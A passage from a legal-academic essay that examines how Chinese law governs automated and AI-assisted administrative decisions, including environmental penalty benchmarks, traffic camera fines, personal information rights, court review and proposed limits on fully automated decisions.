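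A mistake can also make a penalty too heavy. The ministry's guidance treats emissions during a heavy-pollution alert as a reason for a heavier penalty. The Delta draft already scores the alert at 7 per cent, but it also requires an increase, generally up to 180,000 yuan in this case, for aggravating circumstances that the ministry has specified. The draft's articles don't prohibit counting one fact twice, so the alert could raise the penalty twice. An official who knows the table would probably notice this, but if a programmer has coded the two provisions as separate boxes, somebody has to notice it in advance.

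The order of the steps also matters. The draft requires officials to choose the right table, calculate the score, decide on any reduction or increase, and only then propose a penalty, which the agency head or a collective meeting approves. Software that displays 415,000 yuan as soon as someone enters the scores skips the decision on reductions and increases, and the official then has to argue for a lower figure.

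By then the useful evidence may be missing. The ministry tells investigators to use the benchmark as a guide and to supply measurements for its factors, which is sensible because officials cannot apply the table without them. But this also gives a busy inspector a list of what to ask for, and the maintenance log may not be on it. The draft requires a full and objective investigation, which should include the log, but a reviewer who sees only the finished form cannot tell whether anyone asked for it.

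A legal fine can still be too heavy. According to China Daily's *Standards for improving business environment* (2022), a trader in Yulin, Shaanxi, was lawfully fined 66,000 yuan after 2.5 kilograms of his vegetables failed to meet the relevant standards, and many people thought the fine far too heavy. When the statutory minimum is itself too high for a case, a formula that starts from that minimum cannot help, and the official has to look for grounds to go below it.

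### Consistency against justice in the individual case

The legal scholar Liu Xing examines this conflict in *行政裁量中的技术控制* (2022), a conceptual study of digital discretion in government services. His examples go beyond pollution. Police in Bazhong, Sichuan, adopted a penalty system in 2016, and police in Nanjing adopted one in 2017 that was meant to ensure the same penalty for similar cases across the city. In 2021 the tax authority in Liaoning built some of its benchmarks into its tax administration software, which now calculates penalties for routine offences involving filing, invoices and registration.

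Liu Xing accepts that such systems make results more consistent. A shopkeeper who pays 5,000 yuan while a competitor pays 500 for the same violation has good reason to complain, even if both fines are legal. Liu suggests that people who face small fines care less about the exact amount than about whether others in the same position pay the same. He offers no survey evidence, but the claim is plausible. Formulas also leave less room for favours. Zhang Qingbo's *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* (2025), which is mainly about the legal risks of digital regulation, credits automation with removing partiality and emotion from supervision.

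Bribery becomes harder, but a corrupt inspector who can no longer pick the amount can still enter a false fact. Recording the factory's excess as 95 per cent would save it 36,000 yuan, and leaving out the alert would save it 63,000. These lies are riskier than using discretion generously, because a supervisor can check them against the monitor's data and the weather bureau's records. "Effect on neighbours" is easier to distort, since it depends partly on how the inspector describes the complaints.

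Some defenders of calculation even deny that anything is lost. Liu Xing quotes the Taiwanese scholar Chen Min, who points out that officials who decide in person also consider only the important circumstances. A well-designed program may omit fewer of these. This seems right for ordinary cases. A tired inspector could easily overlook the exhaust flow, and a required field in the program prevents that.

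Critics reply that legislators set a range of penalties instead of a single amount because they could not foresee every case, and that drafters of benchmarks cannot either. Liu Xing argues that a written benchmark is still vague enough to leave the official a little discretion, but that code removes it once programmers have paired every listed fact with a result. Zhang adds that a system built on typical cases struggles with small differences between similar cases, and with people whose circumstances call for leniency.

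Designers can, and often should, respond by adding fields. The national calculator corrects for repair and for the size of the business, with −2 for a sole trader and 2 for a listed company. The Delta table for chimney emissions corrects for neither. A family workshop and a listed company with the same readings would get the same score in the Delta but different corrections under the national method. Each method is consistent by its own standard, so somebody still has to decide which differences between offenders should count. Zhang argues that automation moves discretion from the agency to the engineers and developers who choose the variables and their weights.

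The evidence on results is thin. Liu Xing reports that none of the cases Bazhong's police had closed with their system led to a complaint, and that no review had changed a penalty. This is encouraging, but he gives no figures from before 2016 for comparison. A person with an unusual excuse might also see little point in complaining about a number that everyone else receives. A fair test would be to find cases where officials should have departed from the calculation and count how often they did.

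He also worries that officials come to depend on the path the system lays out. Some trust the machine more than themselves, others find it safer to follow, and he expects their judgement to weaken with disuse. His evidence is mainly other scholars' work and one Chinese case, in which traffic police in Zhuhai said they could not adjust a fine because the platform covered the whole province and they could not change its settings. Liu Xing interprets this as officials avoiding responsibility. What the police said may also have been true, and if officers had no way to enter a different amount, changing the software would help more than changing their habits.

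Nanjing's police system is more restrictive. Officers tick the circumstances of the case, and the software produces the penalty. If a superior rejects it, the officers can submit a new proposal but cannot change the ticks to obtain a different result. This stops an officer from trying combinations until the software produces a penalty that favours a friend. It could also stop an officer from correcting a wrong tick, unless someone else can reopen the entry.

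### When an official may depart from the benchmark

The rules require officials to reduce the fine because the manager shut the boiler down, although the table omits this reduction. The reduction therefore follows the Delta benchmark, and a platform that makes officials get special permission for it is badly designed.

A true departure from the calculation is one that the rules do not provide for. Suppose the factory's boiler also heated a nursing home next door, and on a freezing night the manager kept it running for eight hours, until the residents had another source of heat. The score is still 35 per cent, because eight hours falls in the same step as an excess of 120 per cent. The manager did not lessen the pollution, so the usual ground for leniency is missing. He can hardly claim to be blameless either, because he knew what he was doing. Many people would still think a penalty of 415,000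 yuan was wrong.

Article 15 of the draft covers such cases by letting officials adjust the result when applying the rules could be clearly improper or obviously unfair, or when the circumstances the rules assumed have changed. The test is deliberately strict, because letting officials depart from the benchmark whenever a fine felt harsh would bring back the inconsistency it was meant to cure. Sympathy for the manager would not be enough, but the risk to the residents is a reason that would apply to any factory in the same position.

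A departure from the benchmark needs approval, and the papers must go into the case file. The draft doesn't specify who approves it, but it directs provincial departments to simplify the process, which suggests that a local bureau may have to ask the province. The decision must explain how the agency applied the benchmark. Under the ministry's guidance, it must also give the reasons for the amount and respond to the offender's arguments about it. For the nursing home, adequate reasons would identify the residents' need for heat, explain why the table didn't account for it, and show how the official arrived at the new figure. An official with a similar case could not learn any of this from the phrase "special circumstances" alone.

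The offender can start the process. The ministry requires agencies to tell offenders the basis for a proposed penalty in advance, investigate objections to the amount and accept the reasonable ones. Agencies must not raise a fine because the offender objected to it. The manager can then supply the fact the form had no field for, provided the notice shows him the scores as well as the total.

Departures from the benchmark can also improve it. The draft tells provincial departments to study what such cases have in common and add it to the tables, so a few more cases involving nursing homes might lead to a separate row for them. Agencies can also look for these cases deliberately. Liu Xing cites a 2010 newspaper report that Nanjing's environment bureau compared the software's penalty with one that officials reached in a meeting and treated a large gap as a warning.

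The incentives for the individual official are less balanced. An official can accept the 415,000 yuan figure with a click, but departing from it requires giving reasons, getting approval and leaving a record that an inspector may later examine. In its guidance, the ministry warns of legal liability for officials who disregard the benchmark in breach of law or discipline, but it gives no equally explicit warning to those who apply the table without asking why the boiler was running.

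## What Chinese law requires before an official relies on an output

No general Chinese statute authorises or defines automated administrative decisions. According to Wang, no statute forbids them either, and the usual view is that agencies may automate part of a decision. An environment bureau therefore needs no special permission to use a penalty calculator. Officials who use such tools have the same duties as those who work on paper, and these duties come from several laws, each covering a different part of the case.

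### Evidence from cameras and sensors

The most specific rule is Article 41 of the *Administrative Penalty Law of China* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2021), which applies to agencies that use electronic monitoring equipment to record violations. The equipment must pass a legal and a technical review, meet the relevant standards, stand in a reasonable place and carry clear markings, and the agency must publish its location. Each record must be true, clear, complete and accurate. The agency must check that it is, and cannot use a record as evidence for a penalty if it is unchecked or fails the check. The agency must also promptly tell the person what it recorded and make it easy for them to look up the record and respond.

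Most of these duties began with traffic cameras. Yu Lingyun's study of traffic enforcement without stopping the car, *交警非现场执法的规范构建* (2021), traces them to the Road Traffic Safety Law of 2003 and the police rules that followed. Regulators of shipping, markets and the environment later borrowed the model. Yu Lingyun thinks Article 41 leaves considerable room for AI in enforcement, but it is a rule about evidence, so it covers the microphone beside a building site but not a language model that drafts the penalty notice.

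Drivers who sue over a camera fine usually ask to see the device's certificate, and judges check whether it was valid. A court in Qiqihar, Heilongjiang, accepted a device's readings because it had a valid certificate, although the police had produced no maintenance records. Yu Lingyun argues that once a driver raises doubts, the police should also produce the latest maintenance and test records. That seems right, because a camera can be knocked out of alignment soon after it passes inspection.

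### Why the place matters

A camera that works properly can also be badly placed. In April 2021, a drone video circulated online showing 27 vehicles breaking the rules in three minutes at a Y-shaped fork on the Guangzhou–Taishan Expressway in Foshan, Guangdong. People online claimed that cameras there had caught more than 624,000 drivers in a year and that the fines totalled more than 120 million yuan.

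The police denied both figures, as Zheng (2021) reported in *Traffic police fix fork in Foshan freeway*. They counted 184,373 violations from 18 March 2020 to 1 April 2021, mostly illegal lane changes. That is less than a third of the rumoured number but still averages about 485 a day. At the usual fine of 200 yuan, the fines would total about 37 million yuan if every driver paid.

One driver complained that the road had no dotted lines where cars in the left lanes could cross, and no signs telling drivers to change lanes in advance. The provincial government sent a task force. The police and the expressway company then had dotted lines painted, and added an alternative lane and clear signs.

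An officer who checked all 184,373 recordings might have found nothing wrong with any of them, since each could accurately show a car changing lanes where the markings forbade it. To notice the problem, someone has to look at the total and ask why so many drivers make the same mistake at the same spot.

Legislators adopted the revised law, including Article 41, in January 2021, before the Foshan video appeared, and it took effect in July, after the repairs. Article 41 therefore neither resulted from the Foshan case nor governed it, but traffic rules already required reasonable siting. Later that year, the State Council told agencies in its notice on carrying out the revised Penalty Law (2021) to study why violations are frequent in an area and to deal with the cause.

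Drivers have had little success challenging where cameras are placed. Yu Lingyun found no lawsuit directly about an unreasonably placed camera, though some drivers had sued over badly designed crossings or unclear markings. Judges tended to ask whether the driver should have known about the signs, and did not closely examine whether the signs were well placed.

An agency can more easily show that it published a camera's location than that the location was justified. On 1 April 2022 the traffic police of Foshan's Nanhai district announced six new cameras, listed their locations and gave 16 April as the starting date. The notice mentions congestion and accidents in general terms but gives no accident figures or other reasons for any of the six sites, so a driver could not use it to judge whether the cameras belonged there.

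### Checking each record and hearing the driver

The traffic police's 2020 procedural rules require a person to check each recording before it enters the violation system. Yu Lingyun reports that police forces lack enough officers to do this and use auxiliary staff, and he cites an older account of a force that hired members of the public. He considers this lawful because the checkers only filter out faulty recordings and the driver can still object before any penalty.

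That argument is weaker for small fines. A driver can accept a warning or a fine of up to 200 yuan on a self-service platform, which then produces the penalty decision without an officer considering the case. The auxiliary's check may be the only human review. Article 41 requires the agency to check the record but does not specify who should do it or how much time they need.

The 2020 rules also require the police to make a recording available for lookup on the day it enters the system, and to notify the driver or owner within five days. Under the old rules, individual notice was optional. Late notice can lead to more than one fine. A court in Hainan found that it had misled a driver and contributed to repeated speeding.

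Article 41 forbids agencies to restrict the right to respond, whether openly or in disguise, and a badly designed app can restrict it. A 2024 review decision by Guangzhou's municipal government records the application of a driver surnamed Chen, who had tried to contest a camera fine. By his account, he objected through the app that the pictures did not clearly show the place or his car, and that there had been no camera warning. The app rejected the objection the same day with a standard reason. He said he could not find out which office was responsible or reach a person on the hotline. He finally confirmed the penalty and paid because he saw no other way to get a decision he could challenge.

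If his account is accurate, he could submit an objection but had no way to explain it to an official.

### From the evidence to the penalty

Once the evidence is in the file, the Penalty Law's general rules apply to any penalty the platform proposes. Under Article 5, a penalty must be based on facts and fit the nature, circumstances and social harm of the violation. In ordinary procedure, Article 57 requires the head of the agency to examine the results of the investigation and decide whether to impose a penalty. The agency's leaders must discuss complicated or serious cases collectively. A bureau head who approves the furniture factory's fine of 415,000 yuan only because the screen displayed it has skipped the examination required by Article 57, even if the amount is right.

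Article 5 also prohibits agencies from basing a penalty on unpublished provisions, and Article 34 requires them to publish their discretion benchmarks. A penalty rule should therefore not exist only in code. If a programmer doubles the weight of earlier violations when the published benchmark doesn't provide for it, the agency cannot justify the higher fine by citing the software.

The environment ministry's national calculator is a harder case because the published description of its method leaves out the coefficients. The ministry offers the result only for reference, so it can argue that the coefficients are not legal provisions. That argument fails if an official adopts the calculator's amount and can give no other reason for it.

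A software supplier cannot take over the decision either. Articles 20 and 21 let agencies entrust penalties only to organisations that manage public affairs and have staff qualified in enforcement, which rules out an ordinary technology company. Even when an agency entrusts penalties to a qualifying organisation, it remains legally responsible for what the organisation does.

Before deciding, the agency must tell the person the proposed penalty, the facts, the reasons and the legal basis, and must listen to the reply. If it doesn't, Article 62 bars it from imposing the penalty unless the person has clearly waived the right to respond. Zhang worries that officials will assume the system has handled these steps. He wants people to be able to switch to a human official, who would have to accept an objection if it is valid or explain why it isn't.

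A good notice often needs to include more evidence than the camera's output. Cameras in Xiamen, Fujian, recorded speeding cars that belonged to rental companies, but the images identified only the cars, not who had rented them. In a 2025 notice of proposed penalties, Xiamen's traffic police listed rental contracts, driving licences and telephone recordings as well as the camera images. The drivers could see the proposed penalty of 100 yuan and six points, and the evidence connecting them to the cars.

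For a large fine like the factory's, the owner can also request a hearing within five days of the notice. The agency must then base its decision on the hearing record, which would include the manager's evidence that he shut the boiler down.

The 2021 revision added a duty to record the whole penalty process, from opening the case to enforcement. Hu (2021), in *Record-keeping of the Entire Administrative Penalty Process Development, Stipulation and Implications*, welcomes this as remarkable progress for the rule of law. But the law does not expressly require the agency to save what the platform first proposed or whether the reviewer opened the file. Without these details, the record cannot prove that an official considered the case, even if it proves that the official approved the penalty.

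All these rules concern penalties, so they do not cover the courier whose work-injury payment came out 400 yuan too low. The work-injury insurance regulations let him seek review or sue over the amount, and the Administrative Licensing Law requires written reasons when an agency refuses a licence. But unlike Article 41, neither requires anyone to check the tool's output before it affects the result.

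### What the personal information law adds

The Personal Information Protection Law applies to benefits and licences as well as penalties. Article 33 extends it to state bodies, and Wang concludes that these bodies owe people the same transparency and fairness in automated decision-making as private companies do. The law protects individuals, so the furniture factory, as a company, cannot use it to challenge its fine.

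Article 73 defines automated decision-making as using a computer program to automatically analyse or assess things such as a person's habits, interests, finances, health or credit, and to make a decision. Wang notes that Article 24, the main provision on automated decision-making, does not itself define the term.

That definition differs from the concept of an automated administrative decision because it covers online shops as well as ministries and depends on whether a program assesses a person. A benefits system that assesses an applicant's finances and refuses the claim would meet both descriptions. Instant licensing produces an administrative decision without an official, but checking a proposed business name against a list hardly assesses the applicant. A speed camera also fits the definition poorly, because it measures one car at one moment. But the list in Article 73 is open-ended,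 and a court could interpret it more broadly.

Where the law applies, a person can ask for an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights. They can also refuse a decision made *solely* by automated means. "Solely" appears only in the right to refuse, so an official's involvement may end that right, but the text gives good grounds to argue that the person can still ask how the system contributed. If the official only clicked "confirm", the person could also argue that the decision was solely automated.

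The law sets no precise threshold for either right. Zhang suggests allowing refusal when a decision costs a person more than a set amount, closes their business or bars them from an occupation. The law does not specify what the agency must do after a refusal, though the obvious answer is for an official to decide. The traffic platform already works roughly this way, since a driver who disagrees can stop the online process and return the case to ordinary handling.

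Article 55 requires an impact assessment before an organisation uses personal information for automated decision-making or processes sensitive information, which includes medical data. Shenzhen's planned tool for work-injury bills would need one for the medical data alone. Under Article 56, the assessment must examine whether the processing is lawful and necessary, how it affects people, and whether the safeguards match the risk. The organisation must keep the report for at least three years but does not have to publish it, so the courier may never learn whether the bureau looked for wrongful deductions.

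A person can sue if an organisation refuses a request to exercise these rights. When a state body breaks the law, its superior or the data protection authority can order it to correct the problem, and the responsible staff can face discipline. But the law does not automatically invalidate a decision just because the agency skipped the assessment or gave no explanation. The person still has to challenge the decision itself under administrative law.

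Wang doubts that the law restrains the state much in practice. He cites Henan province, where officials in 2022 turned people's COVID-19 health codes red to stop them from protesting over a banking fraud. Only a few low-ranking officials were demoted. The case supports his doubts about enforcement, but it is poor evidence about officials who trust an output too readily, because these officials abused the platform deliberately.

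### The 2025 guidelines on large models

In the October 2025 guidelines, the CAC and NDRC encourage the use of language models in enforcement, including to enter case data, find leads, look up laws and similar cases, write reports and recommend how to handle a case. The models' supporting role allows all these uses, and the guidelines do not specify how much an official must still read or decide personally.

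They do contain some practical duties. Departments must display a prominent on-screen warning about the model's limits and label its output. They should test a model before launch, monitor its accuracy, keep its logs, and audit them regularly. County governments should generally use models provided by higher levels instead of building their own. This saves money and may improve quality, but the officials who sign decisions may have little control over the model.

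The guidelines direct departments to choose reasonable checks for the task, and manual review is only one of those listed, alongside automatic controls on generated text and comparison between several models. This choice makes sense for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but comparing models cannot replace the examination that the Penalty Law requires for a penalty. Two models might also make the same mistake, for instance because both use a benchmark that the province has since revised.

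The guidelines call for strict content review when departments serve the public and businesses, and give question answering and help with paperwork as examples. Their examples do not include draft penalties that only an officer sees, although a mistake there can be much more serious. The guidelines also cover only large models, so they do not apply to a fixed-rule calculator, such as one for the Yangtze River Delta formula.

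The CAC and NDRC describe the document as a "work orientation and basic reference" for government departments. It is guidance and sets no penalties of its own for departments that ignore it. A missing warning label therefore does not by itself make a fine unlawful or give the person fined a right to sue, though it might still be useful evidence. If an officer did not know that a model had written the facts in a draft, the person could argue that nobody had verified them. The legal complaint would then be that the evidence for the fine was insufficient.

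### Testing the decision in review or court

People generally cannot sue over a flag or a camera record alone. Courts in Nanjing and in Yongzhou, Hunan, refused to hear such cases because the police had not yet imposed a penalty. A driver can raise an objection with the police but cannot sue until they issue a decision. A court in Nanyang, Henan, confirmed in 2018 that a driver who accepts a penalty online and pays it can still challenge it. It was therefore reasonable for the Guangzhou driver to accept the fine in order to contest it, though requiring this is absurd.

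The next step is often administrative review (行政复议), in which another government body, usually the local government, re-examines the decision. Since January 2024, the revised Administrative Reconsideration Law has required people to seek review before suing over an on-the-spot penalty, which appears to include small camera fines under the summary procedure. Review has some advantages for the applicant because the agency must prove that its decision was lawful and appropriate, and the reviewing body can change an amount that is merely inappropriate, while a court can change a penalty only if it was *manifestly* improper.

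The Administrative Litigation Law also puts the burden of proof on the agency, which must give the court the evidence and rules it based the decision on. If the agency misses the deadline without a good reason, the court treats the evidence as missing. During the case, the agency cannot collect new evidence from the plaintiff or witnesses on its own. An official who adopts a poorly supported output and plans to find evidence for it later may therefore be too late.

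In practice, the burden of proof can still shift to the driver. Yu Lingyun cites complaints that the police expect drivers to prove their claims that someone copied their number plate. In another Guangzhou review case from 2024, a lorry driver fined 200 yuan said he had never used the road where a camera had recorded his lorry. The police responded with the camera record. That record is evidence, but if the dispute is whether the camera recorded the right lorry, the police can't resolve it by repeating the camera's output. Toll data or a clear picture of the vehicle would be better evidence.

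The Administrative Litigation Law gives courts six grounds for revoking a decision. The four in this table are the most useful against mistakes in a platform output. The other two are exceeding official powers and abusing them.

| Ground | How it could apply |
|---|---|
| Insufficient main evidence | The picture shows a hand at the driver's ear but no phone |
| Wrong application of law | The software used a benchmark that the agency had replaced |
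| Breach of procedure | The system issued the penalty before the person could respond |
| Manifest impropriety | The full 415,000 yuan falls on a factory that kept its boiler running to heat a nursing home |

#### Evidence and technology

Courts have revoked camera fines when the records did not clearly or fully show the violation, as in Yu Lingyun's examples from Jiangxi, Zhuhai and Zhengzhou. But if the remaining evidence proves the case, judges overlook smaller defects, such as too few images, a missing device number or a number plate that is unreadable in one picture. They treat the industry's technical standards as recommendations.

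These rulings came before Article 41 took effect. Under its stricter wording, a record that fails the agency's own check cannot be evidence. A court could now exclude an incomplete record without asking whether the driver probably committed the violation, or it could continue the older approach and treat a record as complete enough if it shows what happened.

Most judges are not equipped to decide how a device works. When a driver named He Kai sued the traffic police of Shanghai's Huangpu district, the court considered whether the police's system had been properly evaluated and tested before use, whether it had an obvious logical or scientific flaw that the agency could not explain, and whether it had attracted so many objections or lawsuits that people could reasonably doubt it. The court did not try to settle the technical argument or call an expert.

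A judge without technical training can apply this test, but it could miss many mistakes, since people may pay a small fine without objecting. A language model can also pass general tests and still invent a fact in one case. To find that kind of error, the court has to compare the decision with the case file, as it would if an officer had written the decision.

#### Procedure and fairness

Courts have sometimes adjusted ordinary procedures to fit the technology. Under the Road Traffic Safety Law, an illegally parked driver who is present and leaves after an oral warning is not fined. A camera cannot give an oral warning, so courts in Shanghai have accepted a fixed sign as the warning. Yu Lingyun objects that this gives drivers less protection than an officer would. He is right, because an officer gives a driver who has already parked a chance to move and avoid the fine, while the sign was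 there before the car arrived.

Signatures have caused more disagreement. Penalty decisions from a self-service platform usually have no officer's signature, although the law requires one without exception. One reviewing body revoked such a penalty, and a court in Luohe, Henan, found another unlawful. But the court in He Kai's case considered the missing signature a minor flaw, and a court in Pingxiang accepted an electronic seal. Yu Lingyun thinks an official seal and document number should be enough to show that the decision came from the police.

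If a procedural breach was minor and had no real effect on the person's rights, the court can declare the penalty decision unlawful but leave it in force.

Arguments about individual circumstances rarely succeed. Yu Lingyun reports that police and judges check claims about emergencies, obstacles or broken lights, but usually accept the camera record. The Zhuhai ruling against a preset fine of 500 yuan shows that a court can object when an agency ignores relevant circumstances. The factory owner in the nursing home example would have a plausible case, and the court could reduce the fine itself. The court would be much less likely to intervene if the owner's only complaint were that a benchmark gave one factor 8 per cent instead of 6.

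If the benchmark itself is wrong, the person can ask the court to examine it together with the decision, as long as it is an ordinary policy document and not a formal government rule. The court can then refuse to rely on it but cannot repeal it. Other people may still be fined under the same formula until the agency changes it.

#### Has anyone sued over automation?

Yu Lingyun cites about thirty court rulings on traffic cameras, some from as early as 2012. These are hard to reconcile with Wang's claim that no Chinese citizen has yet sued the government over automated administrative decision-making. In many of the cases a person had checked the recording, so the decisions might count as only partly automated. But a 2018 case in Chengdu concerned a penalty that the driver had accepted on the police's WeChat platform. The court upheld the procedure because the platform had displayed the violation,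 the penalty, the legal basis and the driver's rights.

Wang may mean that nobody has challenged automation itself under the Personal Information Protection Law. The camera cases do not contradict that narrower claim, since the law took effect only in November 2021, after Yu Lingyun's article appeared. But Wang's broader statement would leave readers thinking that courts have no experience with these systems, when courts have quite a lot.

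### The 2026 court opinions and other new rules

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first opinions on AI disputes. Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes the opinions' 24 articles, which apply existing law without creating new rights or forms of liability. They cover areas such as copyright, patents, the use of a person's face or voice, and evidence. Liability normally depends on fault, and product liability is limited to AI in a physical product, such as a robot.

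The opinions are not designed for lawsuits against government decisions. In the translation published by Mondaq, the preamble names the Civil Procedure Law but not the Administrative Litigation Law, although it adds "other relevant laws". Under one general principle, courts should protect people's rights to information and choice in automated decision-making. A judge in an administrative case could cite this principle to support requiring an explanation of a platform's output, but it is too general to establish how closely an official must check the output.

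The evidence rules also add little in a lawsuit against an agency. Under the opinions, a party that controls key electronic evidence and refuses to produce it without good reason may face an adverse inference. The Administrative Litigation Law is already stricter, because it places the burden of proof on agencies to support their decisions. The opinions could matter more in a private lawsuit against the company that supplied the system.

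Other recent changes concern supervision inside government. New State Council regulations on supervising administrative enforcement took effect on 1 February 2026 and aim to make enforcement strict, impartial and consistent with procedure, according to Xinhua's *China issues regulations on supervision over administrative law enforcement* (2025). Supervisors can look for problems that a single case would not reveal, such as an office that has never changed a proposed fine. In May, the State Council (2026) published regulations for implementing the Administrative Reconsideration Law, which governs the review that people must usually seek before suing over a small camera fine.

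China may yet pass a general AI law. The law firm Merits & Tree (2026) reported in July, in its *人工智能月刊*, that the National Development and Reform Commission wanted to speed up work on one. Chang Tsi & Partners sees no consensus yet on whether China needs such a law.

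## Which decisions may be left entirely to a system

No statute settles which decisions a system may make alone, so Chinese agencies have mostly chosen for themselves. In 2023, Xi'an's approval authority suggested automating simple matters, such as renewals and replacement certificates, if the criteria are clear, the system can read the documents and nobody has to visit a site. Fu objects that "simple" has no clear boundary and that what counts as simple changes as technology improves. It is also unclear who should decide what counts as simple, since an agency that decides this for itself sets the limits of its own power. Legal scholars have proposed several other tests.

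### Only where the law dictates the result

Chinese scholars often start from section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which dates from 2017. It allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the agency has neither discretion nor a "margin of judgement" (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). An agency has such a margin when courts largely accept its assessment of whether a legal condition is met, as with the grading of an exam. Most open legal terms give it no such margin, because German courts fully review how the agency interprets them. Many Chinese scholars go further and would rule out full automation for any decision that depends on an open legal term.

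The argument for this test is that automating a decision loses nothing when the statute already fixes the result, because the legislature has done the weighing. Anyone with access to the code can also check it against the statute. When the law requires officials to do the weighing, as it did with the Zhuhai traffic fine, using a system that always returns the same answer is unlawful. Fu cites the scholar Zha Yunfei, who argues that automated discretion only calculates from past correlations and makes no judgement about what should happen next.

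The test works well for rules that keep cars off the road on certain days based on the last digit of their number plates, but badly when an agency has already made a vague term precise. For example, a public security law refers to "other places for public activities", which seems to require judgement. Police in Zhejiang province decided that the term includes a rented flat with ten or more beds let for three months or less. Software can count registered beds as well as an officer can, but a ban on automating open legal terms would still apply.

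The test can also be too lenient, because it considers only the legal rule and not whether the data are accurate. Fu describes a traffic police system that was linked to a national database of drug users and automatically cancelled the driving licence of a person listed there. If the law requires cancellation for everyone on the list, officials have no discretion, so the decision passes the test. But if an entry is outdated, a driver who has recovered could still lose his licence and, as a result, his job.

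Even in Germany, the ban on automating discretion is only a default. Fu points out that a more specific statute can authorise such automation and would then take precedence over section 35a.

### With the person's consent

Most Chinese systems rely on consent. For example, people can choose to settle their annual income tax through an app or website, by post, or at a tax office. Someone who agrees with the figures saves a trip and loses little. The law already lets people give up procedural rights, such as the right to respond to a proposed penalty, so it would be strange to stop them from choosing a quicker procedure.

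Consent worked much less well for the health codes that local governments used during the pandemic. Applying for a code was formally voluntary, but people needed one to travel, see a doctor, or return to work or school.

Even without that pressure, consent to a decision by the state is unusual, because a driver can't decline to be fined and chooses only the procedure. That choice is free if the driver understands the automated procedure and if the human one is about as quick and no more likely to end badly. Fu describes a driver in Chengdu who used a self-service machine because the queue at the counter was long. He later challenged the fine and complained that the system had given him no chance to respond. The traffic police's app also once required users to accept automated handling in order to register, before there was any decision to consider. The police have since removed the clause.

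Hao Zhibin (2023), in *算法行政的风险场景及其法律规制*, a study of the risks of algorithmic administration, describes a dilemma over whether people can refuse automated penalties. If they cannot, the agency may violate their right to refuse a solely automated decision. If they can, an official decides again, perhaps differently, which may violate the rule against punishing someone twice for the same act. The dilemma seems avoidable, because there is only one penalty if the person can refuse before the automated penalty takes effect, or if the official's decision replaces it.

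A harder problem is that consent covers only the person who gives it. A developer may accept an instant building permit, but the neighbour who loses daylight has not consented to it.

### With permission from the legislature

When people cannot freely refuse, a legislature can decide on their behalf. Fu reports the scholar Zhan Penghe's argument that public power must be traceable to the will of the people and remain under their supervision. Officials get their powers through a chain of laws and appointments. A system that replaces them breaks that chain, so on this view every fully automated decision needs a basis in statute.

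Requiring a statute makes sense for the health code, because a legislature could have debated who should get a red code, how people could correct a mistake and when the system should end. It makes less sense for a certificate that someone requests online and receives in seconds, because nobody is worse off. Fu also cites a German critic's warning that separate permissions for each use would create a "thicket of rules". Under such a requirement, an agency that automated a harmless service before the legislature had authorised it would be acting unlawfully.

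Authorisation also settles only who chooses to automate. A legislature can approve a system that runs on bad data.

### Fu's scheme

Fu concludes that none of these tests works for every decision, and assigns different tests to different types of decision. For every type, the decision must be attributable to the agency, meaning that the agency sets up the system, takes part in its design and issues the decision in its own name. The system must also do the job lawfully, professionally, fairly and responsibly. If it does, Fu argues, nothing in the constitution requires a person to make each decision.

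The next step is to find out where the judgement in the decision comes from.

| Where the judgement comes from | Example | What Fu requires |
|---|---|---|
| The statute dictates the result | Driving on a day when the plate is barred | Notice and consent |
| An official has already judged the difficult part | Shenzhen's registration of certified "high-level talent" | Notice and consent |
| The system applies the agency's own interpretive rules or benchmarks | A speeding fine | Statutory authorisation |
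| A machine-learning model interprets the law or exercises discretion | An environmental fine set by a model | A detailed statute |

For decisions that need consent, the agency must explain how the system will handle the particular case, and a general agreement at registration is not enough. Fu would treat a decision made without valid consent as void. Courts have been more forgiving. In a Shenzhen case, a police system automatically marked a car as due for scrapping, and the authorities cancelled its plates without notifying the owner. The court called this a minor procedural breach.

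The legislature can remove the consent requirement when automation has little effect on people's rights and saves a lot of work. Fu's example is the allocation of car quotas in Shenzhen, where the authority constantly received large numbers of applications. Letting every applicant choose between a person and a system would mean paying for both the staff and the system.

Consent is not enough when the system applies the agency's own rules, because it does not correct an interpretive rule that departs from the statute or a benchmark that leaves out something important. The legislature therefore has to weigh the number of cases, the benefits of faster decisions and equal treatment, and the risk of injustice. Speeding is a good candidate for full automation, since the fine generally depends only on the speed, the road and the limit.

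Fu is strictest about machine learning, because a model trained on past cases can miss what is unusual about a new one, and because an outside company has usually designed the model. Fu therefore requires the authorising statute to have the same rank as the one that created the power. Only a national law can create a penalty that deprives someone of liberty, so only a national law could let a model impose one. The statute must also specify the automation's purpose, the types of decision it covers, the data it needs, and the arrangements for human intervention and risk assessment.

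His own test of DeepSeek supports this caution more than he suggests. In the Baiyin case, the model proposed a fine of 65,000 yuan, over a third more than the 48,000 yuan the officials had imposed.

The scheme works well for Shenzhen's talent registration, because repeating the officials' assessment at registration would add nothing. It is harder to apply to mixed systems, such as a traffic platform that combines a trained model for spotting phones with a fixed table of fines. The table belongs in the third row, but it is unclear whether using the model puts the whole decision in the fourth.

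A more serious weakness is that Fu allows official interpretation of existing law to provide the statutory authorisation. The State Council and its ministries could interpret national laws, and provincial departments could interpret local regulations. This avoids the large number of rules that would otherwise be needed, but it would let a ministry that wants a system give itself permission to use it.

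### Imitating officials or discovering correlations

Chiu Wen-Tsong's *智慧政府資料驅動決策的法治挑戰* (2025), written in Taiwan, divides machine learning differently. An imitating system learns how people decide, while a correlation-discovering system looks for patterns that predict an outcome, whether or not anyone has ever used them to decide. Both can use the same technology. To predict where crime will occur, an imitating system would learn from the places police officers picked in the past, and a correlation-discovering system would learn from the places where crimes happened.

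Critics such as the Taiwanese scholar Chen Hung-Ju argue that software cannot interpret a law by its purpose. Chiu replies that law students learn this skill largely by reading and copying examples, as language models do. He gave GPT-3.5 a classic puzzle about a park that bans vehicles. Its answer was that roller skates would probably be allowed because the ban was about safety and order, but that a tank should not be parked there because it might frighten people and damage the ground.

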